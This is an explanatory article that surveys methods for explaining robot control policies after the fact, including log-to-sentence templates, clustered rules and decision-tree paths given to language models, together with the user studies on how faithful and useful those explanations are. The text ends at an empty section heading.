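# Post-hoc explanation of robot policies in words and pictures, and its use in high-stakes work

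## What is a post-hoc explanation of a robot policy?

A robot's policy is the rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does. A post-hoc explanation is an account of that rule, or of an action it led to, produced in a separate step after the policy exists or after the robot has acted. The explanation may be sentences, pictures or video. People want these explanations because many current robots run policies made up of millions or billions of numbers learned in training, and nobody can work out the rule by reading those numbers.

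A mobile robot carrying supplies along a clear corridor stops, and a worker nearby asks why. The worker can't see most of the possible causes. The robot may have lost track of its position. *Help, Anyone?* (2016), a user study of robot malfunctions, reports that uncertainty about position builds up in long corridors because they have few landmarks. The robot may instead be switching between two routes that score almost equally, with tiny changes in its estimates repeatedly reversing its choice at the corridor's entrance. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) calls this fault "corridor thrashing". Or a sensor may have registered an obstacle that is not there.

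Without an explanation, bystanders guess why a robot acts as it does. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), in *Walking with Robots*, analysed six hours of video of two commercial cleaning robots at work in a large European airport. In one clip, a robot halts in the path of a couple and of a mother with a child. Both groups stop and wait a few seconds, unsure whether to go. When they start to walk around the robot, it sets off again, and the mother has to pull the child along. The halt could be mistaken for giving way. The video is enough to rule that out, but a post-hoc explanation has to identify what in the control software caused the halt, which video cannot do.

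### States, actions and values

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program is trained by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) gives the standard definitions. At each time step the robot is in a *state* s, a set of features such as its position, its speed and the distance to the nearest object. It takes an *action* a, such as moving forward or stopping, arrives in a new state and receives a *reward* r. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, such as a single delivery. Real sensors reveal only part of the state, and researchers call that part an *observation*.

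A policy, written π, may be deterministic, so that π(s) = a, or it may give probabilities. In that case π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. If π(stop|s) = 0.9, the robot stops nine times out of ten in that state. Training aims at a high *return*, the sum of rewards over the episode, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually makes later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

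The *Q-value*, Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Suppose that in the corridor the learned values are 8.3 for stopping and 8.2 for going on. A robot that picks the action with the higher value stops. Anyone who sees both values can tell that the choice was close, but not why stopping scores 8.3. In *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, Sakai and Nagai (2021) criticise work on making learned policies transparent because the agent can ultimately explain only that its action should maximise the cumulative reward.

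A robot policy makes a sequence of decisions, which adds a difficulty that does not arise in explaining how a program labels a photograph. Baier, Keane and colleagues point out in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that a method built for single decisions may identify the features that influenced one action without explaining how that action serves the longer goal. *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024), for example, describes a planner for hospital robots. When a robot and a person meet in a corridor wide enough for only one, the robot should back out, wait at the side and resume once the person has passed. An explanation computed only from the moment of waiting would not show that the robot is waiting to let the person pass.

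### Where policies come from and what an explainer can inspect

Engineers write some policies by hand, including the hospital planner, which runs in named modes. In a test scenario, a modelled pedestrian walks into the corridor and then stands still, and the planner detects the blockage and stops. An explanation can begin from the active mode and the detected blockage, although mode names such as "SingleBand" and "DualBand" will mean little to a nurse.

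Reinforcement learning trains a policy, today usually a neural network, by trial and reward. Imitation learning trains a network to copy human demonstrators, who often steer the robot by remote control. It needs no reward, so there may be no Q-values to help explain the policy afterwards.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are the newest kind of robot policy. Developers take a network pretrained on web images and text and fine-tune it to output robot actions, mostly using demonstrations and sometimes adding reinforcement learning later. Most recent models have three to seven billion parameters. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the policy as π(Aₜ|oₜ), where oₜ contains the camera images, an instruction in words and readings of the robot's own body, and Aₜ is an "action chunk", a short series of future actions. Chunks matter for explanation because an image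 the robot took some moments earlier may have caused the stop that a worker sees.

What an explainer can inspect depends on the type of policy and on who owns it.

| Policy | The rule itself | Logs | Values | Internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written code | Source code, if the maker shares it | Sensor readings, commands, active mode | Route costs, if the planner computes them | Program variables |
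| Reinforcement learning | A network, unreadable as it stands | Observations, actions, rewards | Q-values, if the training method learned them | Yes, for whoever holds the network |
| Imitation learning | A network, unreadable as it stands | Observations, actions, demonstrations | Usually none | Yes, for whoever holds the network |
| VLA with open weights | A network, unreadable as it stands | Images, instructions, actions, any text the model wrote | Usually none | Yes |
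| Proprietary VLA | Usually closed to outsiders | Whatever the robot's operator records | Usually closed to outsiders | Usually closed to outsiders |

Saulières distinguishes *model-specific* methods, which work only on a particular type of policy, from *model-agnostic* methods, which treat the robot as a black box. Model-agnostic methods rely on the robot's observed behaviour or on a simpler imitation of it. A hospital or warehouse that buys its robots will often be able to use only model-agnostic methods.

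Some current systems complicate explanation by using one network to communicate with people and another to control movement. Google DeepMind released such a pair in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a reasoning model that communicates with people and plans the steps of a task, and a VLA, open only to early-access partners, that turns vision and language into motor control. The reasoning model "hands off motor execution" (Hansen and Xu, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). If a worker asks such a robot why it fetched the box, the answer comes from the model that planned the step, but the same model also answers when the worker asks why the arm swung left, a movement it did not compute.

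### Post-hoc explanation and policies built to be readable

Instead of explaining a policy afterwards, designers can build one that people can read. *TREX* (2026) defines such methods as those that restrict the policy to structures humans naturally understand, such as decision trees or short programs. An early robot example is the indoor navigator in *WHY* (2017). Its designers modelled its decision-making on human common sense and qualitative reasoning, so that its spoken explanations could draw on the same reasoning it used to choose the route.

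Restricting a policy to rules short enough to read makes it hard for the policy to take in raw camera images, so developers who want high performance generally choose an opaque network and explain it later. Post-hoc methods leave that network unchanged. Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021) observe in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* that these methods can explain a decision without following the reasoning that led to it. This makes them portable from one robot to the next, but it also means their explanations can be wrong. For example, a surrogate model is a simple policy, such as a decision tree, trained to imitate the opaque one. The tree is easy to read, but the network still controls the robot, and where the two disagree, the tree does not show the robot's actual reasons.

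Explanations also differ in scope. A *local* explanation concerns one action or one run, for example, that the robot stopped here this afternoon because its position estimate had become too uncertain. A *global* explanation describes behaviour across situations, for example, that the robot stops whenever that uncertainty passes a limit, which happens mostly in the long east corridor. The worker in the corridor wants the local explanation, but a manager deciding whether to put up more landmarks needs the global one and cannot safely infer it from a single stop.

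### Plausible sentences that are false of the policy

An answer to the worker's question can include three separate claims. The first is what the robot did, which was to stop at 14:02 and stand still for forty seconds. The second is what the situation was, namely that a person was four metres away and the position estimate was uncertain by about a metre. The third is what in the policy produced the action, for instance that the software halts the wheels whenever the uncertainty exceeds half a metre. Logs are enough to check the first claim, and also the second to the extent that the sensors were right. To check the third, an engineer can look up the relevant line if the code is hand-written. A learned network has no such line, so someone has to test whether the robot would have driven on if the uncertainty had been lower.

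The explanation "It stopped because a person was near" gives a false cause if the robot would also have stopped in an empty building. A check against the log would not reveal the error, since the robot did stop and a person was near. This mistake is easy to make and hard to catch because people expect robots to stop for people.

The usual terms for the difference are plausibility and fidelity. A plausible explanation convinces its reader. An explanation with high fidelity, often called a faithful one, matches what the policy does or computes. *State over Tokens* (2025) makes the same distinction for language models, since the text a model writes before its answer may be a valid way to reach that answer without being how the model reached it. A faithful explanation can still be wrong about the world. If the robot stopped because it mistook a reflection on the floor for a person, then "it stopped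 because it detected a person" is faithful to the policy, and an engineer needs that explanation to find the fault.

In *Trust Through Transparency*, Sotomi, Kodi and Arab (2025) tested a system on a small mobile robot in a hallway and a workshop. Its explanations can sound plausible without reflecting how the robot chose its path. One program captions the camera image and another computes a heat map of its salient regions. A language model then receives the caption and a summary of the heat map, with instructions to write one sentence that begins with "I see" and ends with "a random suitable rerouting phrase". The prompt includes nothing from the navigation planner, and the published algorithm generates the sentence before updating the robot's path, so the phrase can match the robot's next move only through luck or good guessing. Of the 30 participants, who were students and faculty, 73.3%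 agreed that the explanations helped them understand the robot's decisions, but this is evidence only about how plausible the explanations were.

In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) had a four-legged guide robot lead 12 people along an indoor hallway. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the rest wore eye masks. In two of the three test conditions, the language model that produced the explanations received the planner's upcoming waypoints as well as a list of detected obstacles. A phrase such as "Chair on left, moving right" can then be accurate about where the robot is going. But the language model is still inferring that the chair is the reason, because the waypoints don't include the planner's reasons for choosing them. The study measured trust and satisfaction with the explanations, so it doesn't establish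 whether they matched the planner's actual reasons.

A convincing false explanation can be worse than none. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), which is about language models rather than robots, warns that persuasive explanations can make people less likely to notice an error and more likely to rely on the system. In the corridor, a worker who believes the robot is politely waiting will leave it alone, while one who knows it is lost will not send it on towards the stairs.

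### Who asks, and when the answer matters most

Sakai and Nagai distinguish two meanings of "why", "how come?" and "what for?", using the example of a household robot that is sent for a cold drink and goes to the pantry instead of the refrigerator. It could answer "how come?" by saying that a brother drank the cold one that morning, and "what for?" by saying that its owner will then have a cold drink to take out later. The second kind of answer requires a robot that has goals and plans. Sado and colleagues call such robots deliberative, and contrast them with reactive robots, which respond to each stimulus with a single action and keep no model of the world. If an explanation of a reactive robot's behavior includes a purpose, the explainer has probably made it up.

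Needs also differ by role. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft transparency standard from the engineering association IEEE that grades systems from 0 to 5 separately for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. The standard has since been ratified, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023).

- An operator has to decide within seconds whether to wait, restart the robot or call for help. At level 3 for users the draft requires a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and at level 4 one that answers "what would you do if…?"
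- A bystander mostly needs to know which way the robot will go next. Lights and sounds may do this better than sentences.
- An engineer needs the cause in enough detail to change it, down to the sensor, the threshold or the training data. A simplified account that comforts an operator may hide the fault.
- An investigator needs records from before the accident. The levels for this group climb from a recording of the robot's surroundings to time-stamped sensor inputs and motor outputs, then to its high-level decisions, and at level 4 to the reasons for them.

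A robot's specification need not always call for more explanation. In a worked example, a fictional company designs a cleaning robot for hospitals and care homes. Winfield and colleagues require neither the "why" function nor logged reasons, on the grounds that the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. That reasoning would not apply to a hospital robot with a learned policy.

A setting is high-stakes when a wrong action, or a wrong belief about an action, can injure someone, stop costly work or introduce an error that is only discovered later. Healthcare is the clearest example of the risk of injury. Sado and colleagues note that its rules for autonomous agents are strict because any error may harm a patient. In warehouses, errors can stop work. Constantin (2026), in *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots*, reports that the robot maker Nomagic says a VLA halved the number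 of human interventions its robots required. Each remaining intervention begins with a person working out what went wrong.

Errors in assembly are typically noticed late. In November 2026 Google DeepMind introduced a newer VLA, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as the company's most capable. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), describes a pilot on Mercedes-Benz production lines in which a humanoid robot picked metal brackets from bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. The success rate was 96%, over an undisclosed number of trials. A bracket in the wrong place may go unnoticed until someone further down the line reaches for it. By then the robot has moved on, and people have only its logs to help them explain the mistake.

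## How can logged behaviour be turned into sentences with templates?

A robot's log may list thousands of states and actions, and someone who wants to know when the robot stops would have to search it for a pattern. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents a system that searches for the pattern automatically and reports it in an English sentence. Later papers call the method Autonomous Policy Explanation. It works from what the robot did, so it applies to both hand-written control code and learned policies.

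### The steps from log to sentence

A programmer prepares the robot's software once, and the system then answers questions as people ask them.

1. The programmer annotates the code, marking the functions that make the robot act and the variables that describe its state, and gives each action a phrase such as "stop". The programmer also writes a set of predicates. A predicate is a yes-or-no test on the state with a phrase attached. Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes (2021), in *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation*, give the example of a test for being in a certain hallway, paired with the words "X is in the central hallway".
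2. While the robot runs, the system logs each state and the action the robot took in it.
3. When someone asks a question, the system matches it to one of three templates: "When do you…?", "What do you do when…?" or "Why didn't you…?"
4. The system finds the relevant states. For "When do you stop?" these are all the logged states in which the robot stopped, and the remaining states serve as a contrast.
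5. It runs every predicate on every state, which turns each state into a row of trues and falses.
6. It looks for the shortest Boolean expression, meaning a combination of predicates joined by "and", "or" and "not", that is true in all the relevant states and false in all the contrasting ones. The Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard procedure from the 1950s, does this.
7. It replaces each predicate in the expression with its phrase and puts the result into a ready-made sentence.

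People can only ask questions that fit a template, and *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) lists Hayes and Shah's method among those whose templates limit what they can express. But every phrase in an answer comes from a test that a program ran on the log, so the system cannot invent details.

### A worked example

Suppose a robot carries parts around a workshop, and its programmer has written three predicates: H ("a person is near"), C ("I am carrying a part") and B ("the battery is low"). The log contains all eight combinations of true and false values. In the table, 1 means true and 0 means false.

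| H | C | B | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Drove on |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Stopped |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Drove on |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Drove on |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Stopped |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Stopped |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Stopped |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Stopped |

A worker asks, "When do you stop?" The five rows with a stop are 001, 100, 101, 110 and 111. Reading all five aloud would be an accurate answer but a tedious one. The algorithm shortens it by merging rows that differ in a single predicate, since that predicate makes no difference there:

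- 100 and 101 differ only in B, so they merge into 10–, where the dash means "either".
- 110 and 111 also differ only in B, and merge into 11–.
- 10– and 11– differ only in C, and merge into 1––, which is simply H.
- 001 and 101 differ only in H, and merge into –01, which is "B and not C".

No further merging is possible. The algorithm then checks which of the merged terms it needs. Only H covers row 100, and only "B and not C" covers row 001, so it keeps both:

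stop = H or (B and not C)

With the phrases filled in, the robot answers, "I stop when a person is near, or when the battery is low and I am not carrying a part."

Next the worker sees the robot drive past carrying a part, with a low battery and nobody nearby, and asks, "Why didn't you stop?" This is row 011. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022), which adapts the method to teams of robots, sets out the calculation. It treats the state in question as the only relevant state and contrasts it with every state in which the robot stopped. The shortest expression that is true of row 011 and false of the five rows where the robot stopped is "not H and C". The robot answers, "I didn't stop because no person was near and I was carrying a part." The table confirms both reasons, because the robot stopped in row 111, where a person was near,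 and in row 001, where it had no part.

The remaining template gives the weakest answers. The worker might ask, "What do you do when the battery is low?" In the matching rows, the robot stops three times and drives on once. The plain version that Boggess and colleagues describe lists every action in the matching states, so the robot would say that it stops or drives on. Their improved version names the most frequent relevant action instead.

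All of these answers state conditions and leave out purposes. A worker who hears "I was carrying a part" will probably assume that the robot wanted to finish its delivery before recharging, but nothing in the log shows that. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) describes a way to add purposes. An analyst lists goals the agent might have, such as letting a pedestrian cross, and a program estimates from observed behaviour how likely the agent is to reach each goal from each state. Montese and colleagues applied this to data from real driving scenes. If a self-driving car brakes when another vehicle cuts in, the method can produce the explanation that the car stopped because it had a high "intention" to avoid collisions. Montese acknowledges that a high score may only mean that the goal was easy to reach from that state, and is working on a measure that separates intention from ease.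 The explanations are also limited to goals on the analyst's list.

### What Hayes and Shah tested

Hayes and Shah demonstrated their system in three domains, each with a different type of controller. In a grid world, where an agent moves between squares, the policy came from tabular reinforcement learning, which stores its values in a table. In cart-pole, a standard simulated task of keeping a pole upright on a moving cart, the policy was a neural network. In a parts-inspection task, the controller was hand-written conditional logic.

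These demonstrations show that the same procedure can produce readable answers for very different controllers. Hayes and Shah also present the procedure as a way for non-experts to diagnose faults, but they did not measure whether people given the sentences found faults faster or more often, or how often the sentences disagreed with the policy. Later researchers measured both, and the original method did poorly in several of their tests.

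### When the real cause has no predicate

The system's explanations can include only conditions that somebody has written a predicate for. Suppose the workshop robot, like the supply robot in the corridor, also halts whenever its position estimate becomes too uncertain, but nobody has written a predicate for uncertainty. If it gets lost while driving empty, with a charged battery and nobody near, the log will contain a stop in row 000, where the robot usually drives on.

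In Boggess and colleagues' version, a single logged stop is enough to put a combination among the relevant states. All four rows with C false now count as stops, so they merge into "not C", and the expression becomes:

stop = H or not C

The robot's explanation now reads, "I stop when a person is near or when I am not carrying a part." This is false, since the robot drives around empty for much of the day. The sentence also no longer includes the low battery, which does make an empty robot stop.

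A worker could notice that this sentence is wrong. The error is harder to spot if the robot gets lost only in a busy corridor, because every stop caused by uncertainty then falls in a row where H is true, and those rows already count as stops. The sentence stays the same and fits the log perfectly, even if nearby people never caused a stop.

An engineer who suspects the cause can add a predicate U ("I am unsure where I am"), and the expression becomes "H or U or (B and not C)". This works only if the robot logged its uncertainty. For the busy corridor, the log must also include some runs in which the robot was lost with nobody near, or near people without being lost. Otherwise, the engineer cannot use it to distinguish the two causes.

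The shortest expression may use the wrong predicate even when a suitable one is available. Boggess and colleagues trained a simulated team of a drone and two ground vehicles on a small grid, where rescuing a victim takes the drone and a ground vehicle together. They asked when the drone rescues the victim. The plain method produced the rule that it does so when it detects the victim and a certain ground vehicle does not detect the fire or does not detect the obstacle. This rule left out the need for a second robot and included the fire and the obstacle, which are irrelevant to the rescue but happened to separate the logged rescues from the other states.

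Boggess and colleagues corrected this with relevance filters. Before minimising, their system uses knowledge of the task to discard predicates and robots irrelevant to the question. They showed filtered and unfiltered explanations to 116 people recruited through university mailing lists, who answered multiple-choice questions about simulated search-and-rescue maps. Participants got an average of 2.3 out of 6 questions right with the unfiltered explanations and 5.2 with the filtered ones. This improvement depends on the designers knowing in advance what matters. If a policy had learned, against its designers' intentions, to delay rescues whenever a fire was visible, a filter that discarded the fire would remove the real cause from the explanation.

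A log may also fail to show which event happened first. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, studied simulated teams in which each robot sees only nearby squares and there is no shared clock. If one robot finished task B while two others were finishing task C, the logs don't show whether C depended on B. Their templates therefore separate conditions that must be met from those that may need to be. An answer might be that task A must be complete before robots 2 and 4 can do task C, and that task B may need to be. In a study with 21 participants, people predicted the robots' behaviour better with these explanations than with a baseline adapted from Hayes and Shah, on all three types of question. But an explanation with many uncertain conditions can give people little to act on, and in the largest simulated warehouse every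 condition was a "may".

### The cost of exact minimisation

Adding predicates makes it less likely that the real cause is missing, but makes the minimisation much harder. Each term of the expression can require a predicate to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out. Three predicates therefore allow 3³ = 27 possible terms, ten allow 59,049 and twenty allow about 3.5 billion. Tabrez, Hayes and colleagues report that the original method needed 60 to 120 seconds with ten predicates. In Boggess and colleagues' search-and-rescue task with four robots, the original method had not finished after an hour, while the filtered version took about 31 milliseconds.

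Tabrez and colleagues gave up the requirement that the expression fit exactly. Their system helps another agent by warning it about places or outcomes to avoid, and it chooses the predicates for the warning by solving an integer program, an optimisation problem in which each choice is yes or no:

minimise Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ + L Σₖ Σⱼ vₖⱼxⱼ, subject to Σⱼ uᵢⱼxⱼ ≥ 1 for every state i

Here xⱼ is 1 if the warning includes predicate j, and cⱼ is the penalty for including it, such as the length of its phrase. The value uᵢⱼ is 1 if predicate j is true in state i, a state the warning has to cover, and vₖⱼ is 1 if predicate j is true in state k, a state on the route the listener should take. L is a large penalty for warning people off that route. In simulated building evacuations, the program could choose from nearly 10,000 predicates within 50 seconds.

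In one of their examples, two squares in a central hallway are burning. No combination of the available predicates picks out exactly those two squares, so exact minimisation finds no solution. The integer program instead returns "The center hallway is on fire", which exaggerates but is good enough for a warning because it still sends people another way. An equally loose explanation of a policy would tell someone that the robot stops throughout the hallway when it stops in two places.

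### Clustering the log and scoring the text

Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, also replaced exact minimisation, and then measured how closely the resulting text matched the policy. They first ran the older method on four simulated tasks, giving it two levels, "low" and "high", for each feature of the state. It produced no explanation for CartPole, a pole-balancing task, or for MountainCar, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill.

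MountainCar's state has only two features, position and speed, so dividing each into two levels gives four combinations. If the log contains a push to the right in all four, the shortest expression for "When do you push right?" is always true, which leaves no condition to put in the template. The same would happen with the workshop robot if it had stopped at least once in all eight rows. Hayes and Shah had obtained answers for cart-pole, so the failure comes partly from the coarse predicates that Terra and colleagues used in this comparison.

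Their replacement looks for what is typical. It works in four stages:

- A small decision tree for each feature finds the thresholds that best separate the policy's actions. A feature can have more than two levels, for instance from "very low" to "very high".
- For the action in question, a standard clustering algorithm called k-means sorts the logged states into groups of similar ones.
- Within each group, the program keeps the most frequent combinations until they account for a set share of the cases, usually 70%, and discards the rest as outliers.
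- If all the remaining combinations in a group agree on a feature, that feature goes into the group's description. A template joins the descriptions with "or".

A language model translates the user's question into a database query, but it does not write the answer. Terra and colleagues tried three language models for writing the answer and found that the models left out some of the information.

The next step turns each description back into a rule that a computer can run. The rule's weight is the share of matching states in which the policy took the action. If a person was near in 200 logged states of the workshop robot and it stopped in 180 of them, the rule "person near, so stop" would get a weight of 0.9. In each state, the program adds up the weights of the matching rules for each action and picks the action with the highest total. If no rule matches, it uses the one whose conditions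 are closest. Terra and colleagues could then count how often the rules gave the same action as the policy, which is one way to measure fidelity. They could also run the task with the rules in place of the policy.

Their industrial test was a simulated telephone network with seven base stations and 10,000 users. At each step the policy tilts an antenna up or down by one degree or leaves it alone, and receives up to 1 point for signal coverage and quality.

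| What controls the antennas | Levels per feature | Agreement with the policy | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learned policy | – | – | 0.554 |
| Rules from the older method | 2 | 72.0% | 0.527 |
| Rules from clustering, tuned to reduce duplicate conditions | 2 | 70.4% | 0.544 |
| Rules from clustering, untuned | 6 | 78.9% | 0.497 |
| Rules from clustering, tuned for fidelity | 6 | 80.2% | 0.505 |

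The rise from 72% to about 80% seems to come mostly from the finer levels. With two levels per feature, clustering did no better than exact minimisation in this comparison. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, both methods matched the policy less than half the time when limited to two levels, although clustering gave shorter answers, averaging about 24 conditions instead of 57.

Even at 80%, someone who relied on the text would be wrong about one decision in five. The figure for new situations may be lower, because Terra and colleagues scored the rules on the same log they used to write the explanations.

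The rules that matched the policy best earned less reward than the cruder ones. This can happen because agreement counts every decision equally, while some decisions affect the result far more than others. In CartPole the rules agreed with the policy about 73% of the time on average but performed poorly when put in control. Terra and colleagues attribute this to wrong actions in a few critical states. In MountainCar, where agreement reached 94% after tuning, the rules got the car up the hill in some runs.

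None of these four tests used a physical robot. Three were small simulated control problems and the fourth adjusted antennas, and all four used a short list of numbers as the state. A robot that works from camera images would first need a way to turn those images into predicates, which Terra and colleagues leave to future work.

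## How do language models explain a policy?

A template can only combine phrases that a programmer wrote in advance. A language model can write an answer to almost any question, and it can add things a template cannot, such as a guess at what the robot is trying to do. That freedom also lets it write statements that its prompt does not support, which researchers call hallucinations. Much of the design work on these systems goes into supplying information that the model would otherwise have to guess.

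### Rationales learned from human players

Before general-purpose language models were good enough to explain policies, researchers trained smaller networks on explanations collected from people for the purpose. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues introduced this approach in *Rationalization* (2018). They recorded people thinking aloud while playing Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river. They then trained a network, of the type used for machine translation, to turn a game state and an action into an English sentence. When a computer agent played the game, the network produced the sort of remark a human player might have made in the same position.

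Ehsan and colleagues said they aimed to explain behaviour as if a human had performed it. In a 2019 follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation*, they asked people how humanlike and understandable the generated sentences were, and whether the sentences adequately justified the action. These questions all measure plausibility. "I moved left to avoid the car" is a reason a person would have for moving left, and the network could produce it even if cars had no effect on the agent's policy. The approach also needs new human explanations for each new task.

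### From a decision tree to a sentence

Zhang, Guo and colleagues wanted to avoid both collecting human explanations and guessing. Their method, in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, imitates the policy with a decision tree, extracts the part of the tree that applies to the state in question, and puts that part into a language model's prompt.

They train the tree with DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), a standard imitation-learning algorithm that works in rounds:

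1. Run the original policy, record its states and actions, and fit a tree to them.
2. Let the tree choose the actions. Its mistakes lead to states that the original policy rarely visits, so the tree has had little practice in them.
3. Find out what the original policy would do in those states, add the answers to the data and fit a new tree.
4. Repeat from step 2.

The goal is the tree π̂ that disagrees least with the policy:

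π̂ = argmin E[L(s, a, π)], over all allowed trees π

Here a is the original policy's action in state s, and L is a penalty for a tree that chooses something else.

Zhang and colleagues describe the method as needing only observed states and actions. However, step 3 also needs the policy's actions in states it never reached, which a stored log does not contain. Someone has to run the policy on those states, and a hospital that has bought a closed robot may have no way to do this.

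Once the tree exists, the program can follow it from the root to a decision for any state. A tree for the workshop robot might first test whether a person is near. If not, it tests whether the battery is low, and if so, whether the robot is carrying a part. When the robot drives past with a part, a low battery and nobody nearby, the path is:

no person near → battery low → carrying a part → drive on

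The path includes only the features that the tree tested to reach this decision. This barely shortens the description of a state with three features, but a state with a hundred may reduce to a dozen tests. The omitted features are also informative, since if the path contains no test for obstacles, obstacles probably didn't affect the decision.

A short program turns the path into plain statements and adds them, along with the action, to the language model's prompt. The rest of the prompt is the same for every question. It contains a description of the task and the meaning of the path, three example explanations written by a human expert, and a warning that the agent may not be acting optimally.

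The system produces an explanation only when the tree and the policy choose the same action. In the simulated search-and-rescue game that Zhang and colleagues used for most of their tests, the trees matched the policies in 83% to 100% of decisions. The figure was 78% in Pac-Man and 75% in BabyAI, a small grid world where an agent has to reach a named object. BabyAI users would get no explanation for about a quarter of the agent's decisions. Even when the actions match, the policy's choice may have a different basis from the tree's.

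Like the template methods, the tree cannot work directly from camera images. Zhang and colleagues expect the method to suit high-level explanations, such as why a robot went to the kitchen, better than explanations of individual motor commands. They do not expect it to work for tasks, such as neurosurgery, that need specialised knowledge the language model lacks.

### Two behaviours that begin with the same move

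The search-and-rescue game has 20 rooms and two agents. An engineer clears rubble, and a medic rescues victims, some of whom are hidden under the rubble. Zhang and colleagues wrote three policies by hand. Under "rescue", the agents clear rubble and rescue victims as soon as they find them. Under "search", they explore every room first. Under "fixed", they walk a set pattern and ignore everything else. Because the researchers had written the rules, they knew the true reason for every move, and an expert could mark each explanation right or wrong. However, these scores come from explaining simple rules, although the method is meant for neural networks.

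The hardest cases were ambiguous states, in which searching and rescuing lead to the same move and differ only at the next one. An engineer going east, for example, could be heading for an unexplored room or for rubble. GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, wrote explanations from three kinds of prompt, which contained either the decision path, a sample of raw state-action pairs from the policy's runs, or only the current state and action. The table gives the share of explanations that identified the right strategy.

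| Policy and states | Decision path | Raw state-action pairs | Current state only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, ambiguous states | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Search, ambiguous states | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed pattern | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Each figure for rescue and search comes from only 20 explanations, so differences of ten points mean little, but the gap between 90% and 0% is far too large to be chance. A searching engineer's path mostly tests whether rooms have been explored, and GPT-4 could infer from this that the engineer was ignoring the rubble.

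Some of the advantage may come from the format, however. The path was written in words, while the other two prompts encoded each room as a row of ones and zeros to save space.

An explanation could get the agent's strategy right and still get the details wrong. In the ambiguous search states, only 35% of the path-based explanations identified the room the agent was heading for. An operator could therefore rely on "the engineer is exploring" much more safely than on "the engineer is going to room (2, 3)".

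Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4 predict the agent's next action from each explanation it had written. In search and rescue, its predictions from path-based explanations were right 80% to 95% of the time, except when a rescuing agent was about to complete its current goal. Accuracy then fell to 40%, because the path covers only the present decision and contains little about what comes next.

GPT-4 correctly predicted 65% of the next moves from the explanations based on raw pairs, although only 5% of those explanations identified the strategy. The agent mostly went north and south in a fixed pattern, which the model could continue even when the explanation didn't identify the strategy. Correct predictions are therefore weak evidence that an explanation is true.

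In a broader test, another language model, GPT-4o, ranked explanations written by four language models by how well they matched the known reasons. It ranked the path-based explanations first most often in nearly every comparison. Pac-Man was an exception when GPT-4 wrote the explanations. There, GPT-4o ranked the path-based explanation most correct in 32% of cases and the one based on the current state alone in 40%.

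### What people did with the explanations

Zhang and colleagues then showed animations of the search-and-rescue game to 29 people, mostly university students. The participants predicted an agent's next move, read an explanation and predicted again. The language model wrote some of the explanations, based on either the path or raw pairs. A human expert wrote others, and the rest listed the tests on the path in template sentences.

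People predicted significantly better with path-based explanations than with raw-pair explanations, template sentences or no explanation. The size of each advantage is uncertain because the paper's main text and appendix give the same three odds ratios for different comparisons.

| Path-based explanation compared with | Odds ratio in the main text | Odds ratio in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation from raw pairs | 14.2 | 18.1 |
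| Path in template sentences | 18.1 | 4.0 |
| No explanation | 4.0 | 14.2 |

If a person starts with a 50% chance of a correct prediction, an odds ratio of 4 would raise it to 80%, and a ratio of 14 would raise it to about 93%. In both versions, the advantage over raw-pair explanations is larger than the advantage over no explanation. This suggests that people predicted worse with raw-pair explanations than with none, which would make sense if those explanations led them to expect a rescue that didn't happen. But Zhang and colleagues report no direct test of this, and the difference is small by the appendix's figures.

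Participants predicted about as accurately with the path-based explanations as with the expert's. The test relied on only 16 cases in which just one type of explanation led to a correct prediction, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

When participants compared explanations side by side, they preferred the expert's to the path-based ones, and the path-based ones to the template sentences. They showed no significant preference between the path-based and raw-pair explanations, even though the raw-pair ones helped them far less. In interviews, some participants admitted that a raw-pair explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but liked it as much or more because it could have been true of another agent. A developer who asked users only which explanation they preferred would have learned little about which was correct.

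The path reduced hallucinations considerably. Raw pairs sometimes produced more of them than a prompt with no behavioural data, apparently because GPT-4 answered more cautiously when given less information. Participants also had to mark anything false in each explanation, but their marks were not significantly related to the actual hallucinations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably detect hallucinations and that designers have to prevent them at the source. The result is statistically weak (odds ratio 1.6, 95% interval roughly 0.3 to 10), so some participants may have had real skill, but the study does not support relying on users to catch errors.

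### Summarising a whole policy

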